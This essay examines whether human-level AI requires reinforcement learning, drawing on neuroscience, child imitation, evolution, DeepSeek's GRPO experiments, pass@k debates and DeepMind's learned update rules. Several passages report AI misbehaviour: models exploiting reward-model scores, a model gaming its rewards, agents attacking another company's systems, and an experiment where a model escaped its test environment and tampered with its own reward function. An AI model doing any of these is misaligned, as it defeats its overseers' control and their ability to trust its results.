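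### Dopamine without reward

Some dopamine signals seem to teach animals things unrelated to reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, researchers activated dopamine cells in rats that were learning which events followed which. The rats linked the events, but the earlier cues did not become valuable to them. Dopamine's effect here looks more like training a world model than a value function.

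In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues studied mice that heard a burst of tones and had to choose a left or right port depending on the pitch. Dopamine in one brain region, the tail of the striatum, tracked an *action prediction error*, the gap between what the mouse did and how strongly its habits predicted it. If a mouse goes left after low tones 60% of the time, going left gives an error of 0.4, which falls to 0.1 once the mouse goes left 90% of the time.

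The signal shrank as the mice practised, and grew when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. Artificially boosting the signal during a choice made mice more likely to make the same choice after the same sound later in the session, though it had no immediate effect on their movements. However, Greenstreet and colleagues left out eight mice whose recorded signals did respond to reward, because they believed the probes had missed the region. They checked this with microscopy in six of the eight.

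A habit system that only repeats past choices can't learn the task, because a mouse that starts by choosing at random will go on choosing at random. In a computer model, Greenstreet and colleagues therefore paired it with an actor-critic system that learned from reward. The pair learned faster than the actor-critic alone, and the habit system gradually took over. Consistent with this, switching off cells in the tail of the striatum in mice had little effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time.

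This arrangement resembles distillation within a single brain, where one part uses rewards to find good actions and another copies those actions without using rewards. An expert mouse that relies on its habits is like the network that imitates a Q-learning agent, except that the mouse's teacher is in the same brain and can take over again if the habits stop working.

### Do children learn by copying?

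The mice were copying themselves, but people also copy one another. Patel suggested to Sutton that children start by imitating, for example by trying to make the sounds their mothers make. Sutton pointed to the first six months, when he sees infants wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them how. A baby may want to make a sound she has heard, but she can't observe the muscle movements that produced it.

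Evidence about newborns has moved in his favour. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues or opened their mouths. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) followed 106 infants from one to nine weeks of age and tested their responses to eleven gestures and other models. The babies stuck out their tongues about as often when an adult did something else as when an adult stuck out theirs. Meltzoff and others have disputed that study's methods, but it is no longer safe to assume that people are born imitating.

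Older children imitate a great deal, sometimes even when it doesn't help. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and children aged three to four how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some pointless steps. When the box was transparent and the steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them, but the children kept copying them.

Learning to speak seems to combine copying with feedback. Michael Goldstein and colleagues (2003) asked mothers of eight-month-olds to respond immediately to their babies' babbling with smiles and touch. These babies began to make more speech-like sounds than babies who got the same attention at unrelated times.

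Songbirds show how imitation and reinforcement learning might fit together. A young zebra finch memorises an adult's song, then practises for weeks until its own song matches. Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues (2016) played distorting noise over parts of adult finches' songs. Dopamine cells fired less after a distortion, and more when a distortion the bird might have expected didn't come, even though the finches weren't earning food. The adult's song seems to give the bird a standard for scoring its own attempts. Sutton told Patel that psychologists know of no basic animal learning process called imitation. He is right that a demonstration doesn't supply the muscle movements, but he underrates its ability to give the learner a goal.

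Patel's better argument concerned skills that nobody could discover alone. He used the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which takes many steps that a beginner can't reason out. Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gives another example that is even harder to learn by trial and error. Bitter manioc, a root crop, can release cyanide, and people in the Colombian Amazon spend days scraping, washing and boiling it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but slow poisoning can take years to show. A cook who skipped the other steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong, so she would learn from her own rewards to keep skipping them. She does better to copy every step her elders take, even those that look pointless, as the children did with the box.

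Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called imitation "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning". Patel had earlier pointed out that no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors, and Sutton had answered that someone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Sutton's view is plausible as a description of how animals learn in general. But a human-level AI has to match people on intellectual tasks, and law, medicine and engineering consist largely of what people learned from other people. Imitation could therefore provide most of what we want from such an AI, even if it is a small addition to the way a squirrel learns.

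### Is evolution a form of reinforcement learning?

Some abilities need neither practice nor a teacher. Many spiders, for example, spin a good web on their first attempt. Within a single spider's life, this skill is like a rule that a programmer wrote by hand, but natural selection produced it through a very long process of trial and error.

Natural selection is much like the evolutionary methods that count as reinforcement learning on the middle reading. Animals inherit different behaviour, and those that leave more descendants pass more of it on. This involves no value estimates or gradient, so it doesn't fit the narrow reading. The comparison with evolutionary methods is a little loose, because nobody assigns the animals a score. "Fitness" is our name for how many descendants an animal leaves, and it changes as competitors and predators change.

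Evolution could not have given people most of what they know. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, so storing one bit for each would take more than 10,000 times as much space. Genes can specify general wiring, ways of learning and what feels good or bad, but much of the rest has to come from experience. Evolution corresponds to the outer procedure in the bandit experiments, and an animal's own learning corresponds to the inner one.

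Evolution is a search by trial and error, but it seems better to treat that separately from the question of whether an individual system must learn from its own rewards. If evolution counted as reinforcement learning, every human ability would have reinforcement learning in its history, but so would a network that engineers chose by training twenty on text, testing them all and keeping the best. Hardly anyone who says that human-level AI needs reinforcement learning has that kind of selection in mind.

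### From brains to machines

Byrnes's argument depends on the claim that a system must use temporal-difference learning to reach human-level intelligence. Even if the dominant theory of dopamine is entirely correct, human brains show only that a system using it can reach that level.

The weaker conclusion needs care too, because people learn from rewards but also predict neutral events, repeat habits, copy each other and start life with useful wiring. Human intelligence shows that this mixture works. Schultz and colleagues mention that animals learn more slowly to press a bar for food when drugs block their dopamine receptors. The reward system therefore matters for learning in animals that have one, but an AI built differently might not need one.

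The best reply appeals to evolution again. Natural selection has acted on an enormous number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Reward learning is widespread, and dopamine changes the connections between neurons in invertebrates as well as vertebrates. Brains use a lot of energy, so a method that worked as well and used less should have spread. If nothing replaced reward learning, perhaps no other method works.

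This evidence deserves some weight because nobody can tell animals in advance what will turn out well in a particular place, and a human-level AI working in the open world would face the same problem. Animals evolved to find out for themselves. That supports the middle reading for systems in use, as does the two-button argument.

But evolution could select only among traits that animals could grow and pass on. The absence of wheels in large animals, for example, tells us little about whether vehicles should have them. Engineers can copy a trained network in minutes, but animals can't copy the connections of a trained adult brain into a newborn. Nor could any animal start life by reading most of what people have written, and writing itself is recent. Evolution therefore never selected against distillation or pretraining, because neither was available. Shared ancestry weakens the argument further.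 If flies and monkeys inherited reward learning from a common ancestor, it evolved once rather than separately in each, and it may have persisted partly because it is hard to replace a part that other parts depend on.

A huge number of species also learn from reward, but only one evolved human-level intelligence. Something other than reward learning, or something added to it, must explain the difference, and the ability to learn from one another is among the leading candidates.

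## What current AI systems show

AI companies can train a system on a large part of what people have written before it takes any action, which evolution could not do. They then train it further with rewards, so the best current systems do use reinforcement learning. It is harder to tell how much reinforcement learning adds and whether another method could replace it.

### How companies build the leading systems

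Training starts with pretraining on text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the contents. In the model's system card, Anthropic says it uses crowd workers for "preference selection", which usually means choosing the better of two answers.

People can't judge every answer that a language model writes during training, so engineers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the predicted probability that a person will prefer A to B is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's score minus B's. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%. Once the predictions fit people's recorded choices, engineers use the score as the reward when they train the language model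 by reinforcement learning.

A model can learn to exploit flaws in the scores used as preference rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek about its R1 model, describes a final training stage of 1,700 steps that used preference rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek had found that using them for longer could teach the model to get high scores without giving better answers.

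A simple program can check the answers to some tasks, for example by comparing a model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. Developers call such a task, together with its reward, an RL environment.

The two leading American companies use reinforcement learning on a large scale. OpenAI paused some training to improve its safeguards after its agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and restarted a large frontier run on 28 August. It had earlier described its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run as on hold.

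Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February the company threw away three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview, which had started to game its rewards. In April the company stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month, and in that time it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks. Competing companies would hardly go to this trouble if reinforcement learning were a minor step in training.

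Neither company says how much of its models' ability comes from rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips, but the figure doesn't separate the stages of training.

An experiment at Anthropic isolates an effect of rewards. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model misbehaved less. This is reinforcement learning in the first of the four senses distinguished earlier, because rewards for the model's own actions changed how it behaves. But the experiment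 is about how a model is inclined to behave, whereas researchers mostly disagree about its abilities.

### Four answers to one question

DeepSeek trained its models with *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the model writes four answers, each with its working. Two of them reach 408, which is right, and earn a reward of 1. The other two are wrong and earn 0. GRPO gives each answer an *advantage*:

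advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5 here, so the right answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. A different set of results would give different advantages.

| Right answers out of four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
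| 2 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

The update then makes every token of a right answer more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely, in proportion to the advantage. This is the policy-gradient rule from the two-decision problem, with the advantage replacing the return. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probabilities and penalises the model for becoming too different from an earlier version of itself.

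PPO, an older policy-gradient method, also needs a learned value function, usually a second network about as large as the model being trained. This network must predict from a partial answer how well the finished answer will do, which DeepSeek considers very hard when only the final answer earns a reward. GRPO instead compares each answer with the others in its group. It still counts as reinforcement learning on the narrow reading because it follows a policy gradient, but nobody builds a value function into the model.

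DeepSeek also tried a method closer to AlphaGo's, a tree search guided by a value network, but couldn't get the model to keep improving this way. There are far more ways to continue a text than a board game, and the value network was difficult to train.

In the first row of the table, all four answers are wrong, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO can therefore only strengthen what the model already does at least occasionally.

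### What DeepSeek's experiments found

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the purest test of reinforcement learning on a large model. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and gave it no examples of good reasoning. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. In each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all.

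The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for strong school students. The model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. (Accounts based on the paper's first version, such as *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), give 71.0%.) The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its steps and try alternatives. Some of the gain came from allowing longer answers, since the score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training.

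Nobody had explicitly taught the model to check its work, but it had probably read examples. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in the pretraining text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether reinforcement learning works without such examples, DeepSeek also applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before the first model built for long reasoning. The trained model scored 22.3% on the same competition, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions. So the method can work without such examples, though the score was much lower than that of DeepSeek's own model.

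Pretraining mattered a great deal. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on two smaller general models, but their results on the competition did not improve meaningfully because they started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. Reinforcement learning worked well only once the company applied it to larger models.

The paper also compares reinforcement learning with distillation. DeepSeek trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized pretrained model, by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. It trained another copy without rewards to imitate 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1.

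| Test | Trained on rewards | Trained to imitate R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (easier maths) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

A better training procedure can improve the results in the first column. *DAPO* (2025) reports 50% on the AIME with the same starting model and half as many steps, compared with 30% for GRPO without DAPO's additions. But 50% is still far below 72.6%. The gains from reinforcement learning on small models can also be overstated. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models that others had trained with reinforcement learning, starting from the smallest distilled version of R1, and found that most were not meaningfully better than that version.

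For a model of this size, imitating a good teacher model worked better than reinforcement learning. The student model was never rewarded for its own answers, but its skill came from a teacher trained partly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek thinks that progress beyond human intelligence may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

### Does the training add new abilities?

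The first row of the GRPO table suggests that reinforcement learning may only make a model more likely to give answers it could already give. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right.

If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model (the pretrained model before reinforcement learning) solves A 10% of the time and B 1% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

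| Attempts | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

A model trained with reinforcement learning is far better than its base model on the first attempt, but the base model solves more problems with enough attempts at each. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems, across several model families. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. During one training run, the score for single attempts on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score for 256 attempts fell.

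They also checked whether the trained model's answers were new to the base model. On two sampled competition problems, the base model gave those answers about the same high probability as its own most likely answers. In contrast, a small model trained to imitate R1, a method called distillation, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently learned ways of reasoning that the base model lacked.

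One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach a correct answer by luck. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed blindly 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on an easier test and for 5 of 6 on the AIME. This is evidence against luck as the explanation, though six AIME problems is a very small sample.

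Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) replied with a stricter measure that counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. They used another language model to judge the reasoning. By this measure, the model from *DAPO* stayed ahead of its base model on the AIME with up to 1,024 attempts. A language model can misjudge reasoning, so this result isn't conclusive, but it weakens the claim that base models always catch up.

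In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that earlier training runs were too short. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of problems, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were smallest where the starting model was already strong, as in much of mathematics, which may explain why Yue and colleagues saw so little improvement. Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could change their result. The dispute has continued with *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose title contradicts Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

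Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It would need about a trillion attempts to get all 40 right once. If training on shorter problems raises its reliability to 95% per step, it solves the long problem 13% of the time. In one sense the model has learned nothing new, because the base model could already do every step, but it can now solve a problem that the base model could not solve in practice.

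Pass@k also doesn't measure whether a model can pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. DeepSeek reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length, scored 9.3% on the AIME with single answers and only 13.4% with the most common of 64 answers. An answer that turns up once in 256 attempts is of little use to anyone who can't recognise it as correct. A human-level system has to be reliably right, and reinforcement learning helps with that even on the deflationary view.

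Results from 2026 make it harder to believe that these systems only repeat known solutions. For more than a decade, the best proven bound was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the bound to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra helped to lower it to 186. But this is not evidence about which stage of training made the difference. To find that out, someone would have to give Astra's base model the same problem, many attempts and a way to check its proofs.

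### Getting more out of the base model

If reinforcement learning mostly makes good answers more likely, a better way of drawing answers from the base model might do the same. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025). Their method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here the fourth, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% would end up at about 87%, 11% and 2%.

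Sharpening the probabilities of whole answers has a different effect from sharpening each token separately, as the usual "temperature" setting does. Suppose a model starts with "First" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, and with "Suppose" 40% of the time, always followed by the same continuation. If the probabilities of the opening word are raised to the fourth power, the model starts with "First" 84% of the time. If the probabilities of whole answers are raised to the fourth power instead, it gives the "Suppose" answer more than 99% of the time, because each "First" answer has a probability of only 6%. Sharpening whole answers therefore favours openings that lead to a single high-probability answer.

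Nobody can list all possible answers, so Karan and Du's program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and compares probabilities to decide whether to keep the change. They tested it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared the results with those of the same model after GRPO training on maths problems. On MATH-500, the base model scored about 50% with ordinary sampling and 75% with the new method, while the GRPO model scored 79%. On a programming test that the GRPO model had not been trained for, the new method scored 57% and the GRPO model 54%. The new method used no reward or training, but it generated roughly nine times as much text.

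In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model with GRPO and random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards, so part of the improvement did not depend on which answers were right. This is the best evidence that the improvement came from abilities already in the base model. But Qwen models are unusual, since models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. It would be unwise to conclude from Qwen alone that rewards are dispensable.

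The base model also relied on reinforcement learning in the fourth sense described earlier, which is copying a system that learned from rewards. Its developers had generated some of its pretraining data with an earlier Qwen model that they had trained with reinforcement learning.

### Random changes and written advice

Two other substitutes keep the rewards but drop the policy gradient. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues made 30 copies of a language model, changed every weight in each copy by a small random amount, and scored the copies on a task. They then moved the original model's weights towards the changes in high-scoring copies and away from those in low-scoring ones. For example, if copies in which a certain weight had been raised tended to score higher, that weight went up a little. They repeated this process many times.

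The main task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Qwen2.5-3B solved about 10% of the puzzles at first. PPO and GRPO raised this to about a third at best, and evolution strategies raised it to about 60%. Surprisingly, evolution strategies can train billions of weights using 30 random changes at a time. However, Countdown is a narrow task, and the comparison depends on how well the researchers tuned PPO and GRPO.

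*GEPA* (2025), by Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues, improves the instructions in a prompt without changing the model's weights. A language model reads a record of some attempts, including the scores and any comments on what went wrong, and writes revised instructions. The program tests them and keeps those that do well. For a question that needs facts from several articles, for example, new instructions might tell the model what to look for in its second search.

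On four tasks, the model Qwen3-8B scored 49% on average at the start, 51% after GRPO with 24,000 attempts per task, and 61% after GEPA, which needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. This efficiency makes sense, because a sentence about why an attempt failed contains much more information than a 0 or a 1. But GRPO had barely improved the model on some of these tasks, which made it easy to beat. On competition maths, which the researchers added later, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%. Advice may help more with organising a task than with the reasoning it requires.

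### Planning towards a picture

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long advised researchers to rely less on reinforcement learning, though he doesn't claim that a system can do without it entirely. He recommends *model-predictive control*, in which an agent plans with a world model, takes the first action of its plan, observes the result and plans again. He would use reinforcement learning only when a plan doesn't have the predicted outcome, to correct the world model or the *critic*, the part that estimates how good an outcome will be.

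V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta presented in 2025, puts the advice into practice. The researchers trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict hidden parts of a scene. The network predicts an abstract summary of those parts rather than their pixels, so it can leave out details that nobody could foresee. The researchers then used less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings to teach it how the arm's movements change the camera's view.

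Someone gives the robot a task by showing it a picture of the goal. The program generates many sequences of movements, predicts the scene that each would lead to, and measures how far the prediction is from the picture. It narrows its search to the most promising sequences, carries out the first movement of the best one, and starts again.

In two laboratories that had contributed no training data, the robot picked up a cup and moved it to the right place in 80% of trials. The baseline, a system trained to imitate recorded robots, succeeded in 15%. With a box, the figures were 65% and 10%. The researchers helped the robot by supplying pictures of intermediate stages, such as the cup in the gripper. Planning each movement took about 16 seconds. They didn't compare the system with one trained by reinforcement learning, so the result supports planning over imitation more directly than it supports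 LeCun's advice.

The training used no rewards. During planning, the distance from the goal picture serves partly as a reward, but the program calculates it for imagined outcomes and doesn't learn from it. The program is like the agent with a known goal that learns how a heating system works and then plans. This method works because a picture can specify where a cup should go, but it is much less obvious what picture would specify a good legal argument or a happy customer.

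### Used by the best systems, but required?

Whether the substitutes count as reinforcement learning depends on the reading of the term. The narrow reading requires value updates or a policy gradient, while the middle reading requires only learning from evaluated trials.

| Method | Where rewards or scores come in | Narrow | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | every answer | yes | yes |
| Evolution strategies | each changed copy of the model | no | yes |
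| Revising prompts (GEPA) | each set of instructions | no | yes |
| Distillation from R1 | only in the teacher's training | no for the student | no for the student |
| Sampling whole answers | nowhere | no | no |
| Planning with V-JEPA 2 | nowhere in training | no | no |

On the narrow reading, the evidence suggests that human-level AI does not need reinforcement learning. Distillation, evolution strategies, GEPA and sampling whole answers each beat a policy gradient on at least some tests without using one, though distillation relied on a teacher that had been trained with one. These tests used small or mid-sized models, and nobody has published a frontier system trained in one of these ways. But the experiments give no sign that the updates covered by the narrow reading can do something that no other method could. Engineers may prefer these updates because they are well understood and make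 good use of the available hardware.

Reinforcement learning is harder to avoid under the middle reading. Evolution strategies and GEPA both try things and keep what scores well, and R1's students depend on a teacher that did. The two methods that use no evaluated trials have achieved less. One recovers most of a modest improvement in a small model, and the other has been used to move cups and boxes. They show that some useful skills don't need rewards, but not that a system could reach human level without them.

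Leading companies use reinforcement learning, but this is only weak evidence that they have to. Once one company had shown that the method worked, the others had good reason to copy it instead of spending as much on an untested one, although some new companies now intend to take that risk. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's launch that he personally believes the company has reached artificial general intelligence, Axios reports. If he is right, combining pretraining with reinforcement learning is enough for human-level AI, but that doesn't show that both are necessary.

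A fair test would give another method the same data and computing power as a frontier model. It would also keep evaluated trials out of the method's training and out of the training of whatever produced its data. This last condition gets harder to meet every year, because models trained on rewards write a growing share of the text on the internet.

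## Reasons to stay open to other methods, and reasons to commit

Nobody has run such a fair test, so engineers have to choose a method without knowing how it would turn out. Silver's advice in 2020 was to stay modest. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that present reinforcement learning methods might have "a lot of legs", but that they might also lack something. His argument was roughly this:

1. The field is young.
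2. In a young field, the best methods often lack something that people discover later.
3. So we shouldn't assume that a human-level AI will use the methods we have now.

Even if our methods lack something, other methods won't necessarily replace them, because the missing piece could be an improvement to reinforcement learning. Silver wondered in the same interview whether people would look back on today's algorithms as naive first steps or still use them in 10,000 years. He expected simple, clear ideas to last longest, and trial and error is a simple idea.

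It is easier to show that current methods are missing something. A learner driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours on the road, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. A learner who averages 30 miles an hour would cover 1,500 miles in that time, so Waymo's cars have driven over 100,000 times as far. The comparison is a little unfair, because a teenager has spent 16 years learning to see and move. But the gap is so large that there is probably a much better way to learn from experience, and that way might or might not depend on rewards.

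### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Silver's own programs are a good test of his advice, because his team replaced parts of them several times.

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began with a network trained to predict strong human players' moves in about 30 million positions. A copy of this network then improved by policy gradient, playing against earlier versions of itself, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. Another network, the value network, learned to predict the winner, and a tree search combined the parts. The search worked better when the original network suggested moves than when the stronger copy did, perhaps because people consider a wider variety of good moves.

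AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games and started from random play. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, but its designers still gave it the rules, which its search needed to work out the result of each move. MuZero (2019) instead learned the model that its search used. This model predicts only the reward, the value and the likely best moves, which are what planning needs, rather than the whole board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a record on Atari games.

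| Program | Learned from human games | Rules used in the search | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | yes | given | policy, value function |
| AlphaZero | no | given | policy, value function |
| MuZero | no | learned | policy, value function, model |

The team repeatedly removed what people had supplied but kept the policy, the value function, the search and the practice games. Going by this table, Silver was right to be modest about the details, but the family of methods stayed the same.

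But the years before AlphaGo give a reason to stay open to other methods. Silver told Fridman that his doctoral work, which applied reinforcement learning to Go, was missing important pieces. One was Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom developed for Go in 2006. Programs that used it reached master level on small boards but got stuck at the level of strong amateurs on the full board. The other was deep neural networks, which transformed image recognition shortly before AlphaGo. Someone who had backed the reinforcement learning of 2005 and ignored everything else would have been right that trial and error mattered, but would not have built AlphaGo.

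### A learning rule that a machine found

People designed all these methods. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a DeepMind team that included Silver, let a machine design the learning rule itself.

In Q-learning, a person wrote the formula that determines how far to correct an estimate after each reward. In the new system, DiscoRL, a neural network called the *meta-network* replaces this formula. It takes in a short stretch of an agent's experience, including the rewards, and outputs targets for the agent to move towards. If an agent waits half the time in state A of the two-decision problem, for example, the meta-network might set a target of 60%, and the agent would adjust its weights to wait more often.

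The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. To improve it, the researchers let many agents learn from its targets in different games. They then calculated how each weight in the meta-network had affected the agents' later rewards, and changed the weights to increase those rewards. After many rounds, they froze the meta-network and used it to train new agents from scratch.

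Disco57, a rule discovered using 57 Atari games, averaged 13.86 on those games after the best and worst quarters of the results were left out, according to paper notes on *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). On this scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human tester. Disco57 beat the published human-designed rules and took less time to run than MuZero. It also beat existing methods on ProcGen, a set of games not used to discover it. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using 103 games. It performed about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on almost everything else.

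In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) later tried Disco103 on a much smaller scale. He trained five small agents on each of six tasks and compared them with DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning that DeepMind published in 2015. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
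| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

The old rule won four of the six. This suggests that a machine-made rule, like a human-made one, can be excellent in conditions like those it was developed in and ordinary elsewhere. It doesn't refute the DeepMind result, because Gaspard's agents were smaller, practised far less and read the Atari console's memory instead of the screen.

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to value functions and temporal-difference learning. The newer system gave its agents extra predictions with no assigned meaning. These came to carry information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's future choices would be, which an ordinary value function doesn't supply. But the rule it found also used later predictions to correct earlier ones, as temporal-difference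 learning does, and the researchers had built an estimate of action values into every agent.

DiscoRL learns from evaluated trials, so it counts as reinforcement learning on the middle reading. That was almost inevitable, because the search that produced it covered only ways of learning from rewards and so couldn't have shown that rewards are unnecessary.

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) started another search from existing programs. They had a language model rewrite the code of three standard algorithms, DQN, PPO and SAC (an actor-critic method for tasks such as simulated walking). The rewritten programs did better than the originals on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with a median gain of 40% for SAC. When the search began from other people's well-tuned versions of SAC, the median gain on nine tasks was only 2.6%. Some of the smaller gains may be luck, because the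 researchers picked each winner from up to five finalists by its score in the final tests. Well-tuned members of this family of methods seem to have little left to gain from small changes, at least on familiar tasks, but these results are little evidence of what a large change could do.

### Leading methods have lost before

The history of AI is a broader reason to stay open to other methods. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network. By 1971 researchers had largely moved on to writing rules by hand, but neural networks later replaced most of those rules. Silver blames the long neglect partly on the mistaken intuition of people who worked with perhaps 50 artificial neurons. They expected learning to get stuck, and could not see that very large networks almost always have some way left to improve.

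If experts were wrong about neural networks for decades, they could be wrong about whatever they neglect today. But the same history is also a reason to commit, because neural networks survived thanks to researchers who kept working on them when most of the field had given up.

The argument from history also gives little indication of when the leading method will be replaced. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing its place each year. It has a 59% chance of lasting five years but only a 12% chance of lasting twenty. If human-level AI is five years away, researchers will probably build it with today's methods, even though other methods will eventually replace them. Replaced methods also tend to survive as parts of their successors, as tree search did in AlphaGo.

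### Who can claim the bitter lesson?

In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Sutton argued that these replacements follow a pattern. In his view, researchers keep building human knowledge into their systems, which helps at first but later holds them back, and general methods that use growing computing power overtake those systems. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation.

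Defenders of large language models cite the essay in support of them, since these models improved mostly by using more computation. Sutton told Patel that the models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to run out of human text and lose to systems that get their data from experience. Patel replied that most future computation may well go into learning from experience, and asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for it. Sutton agreed that this isn't a bad idea in principle, but said that in practice people who start from human knowledge get locked into it.

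AlphaGo Zero is his best evidence. The researchers trained a second network with the same architecture on human games. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only from its own games, soon beat it. So human knowledge can hold a system back even when it helps at first.

But Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can play millions of games quickly and determine with certainty who won each one. AlphaZero still used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its practice games. A program can't practise medicine or run a company millions of times a day, so learning from human text first helps much more in those fields. DeepSeek's results support this, since reinforcement learning worked well for the company only on large pretrained models.

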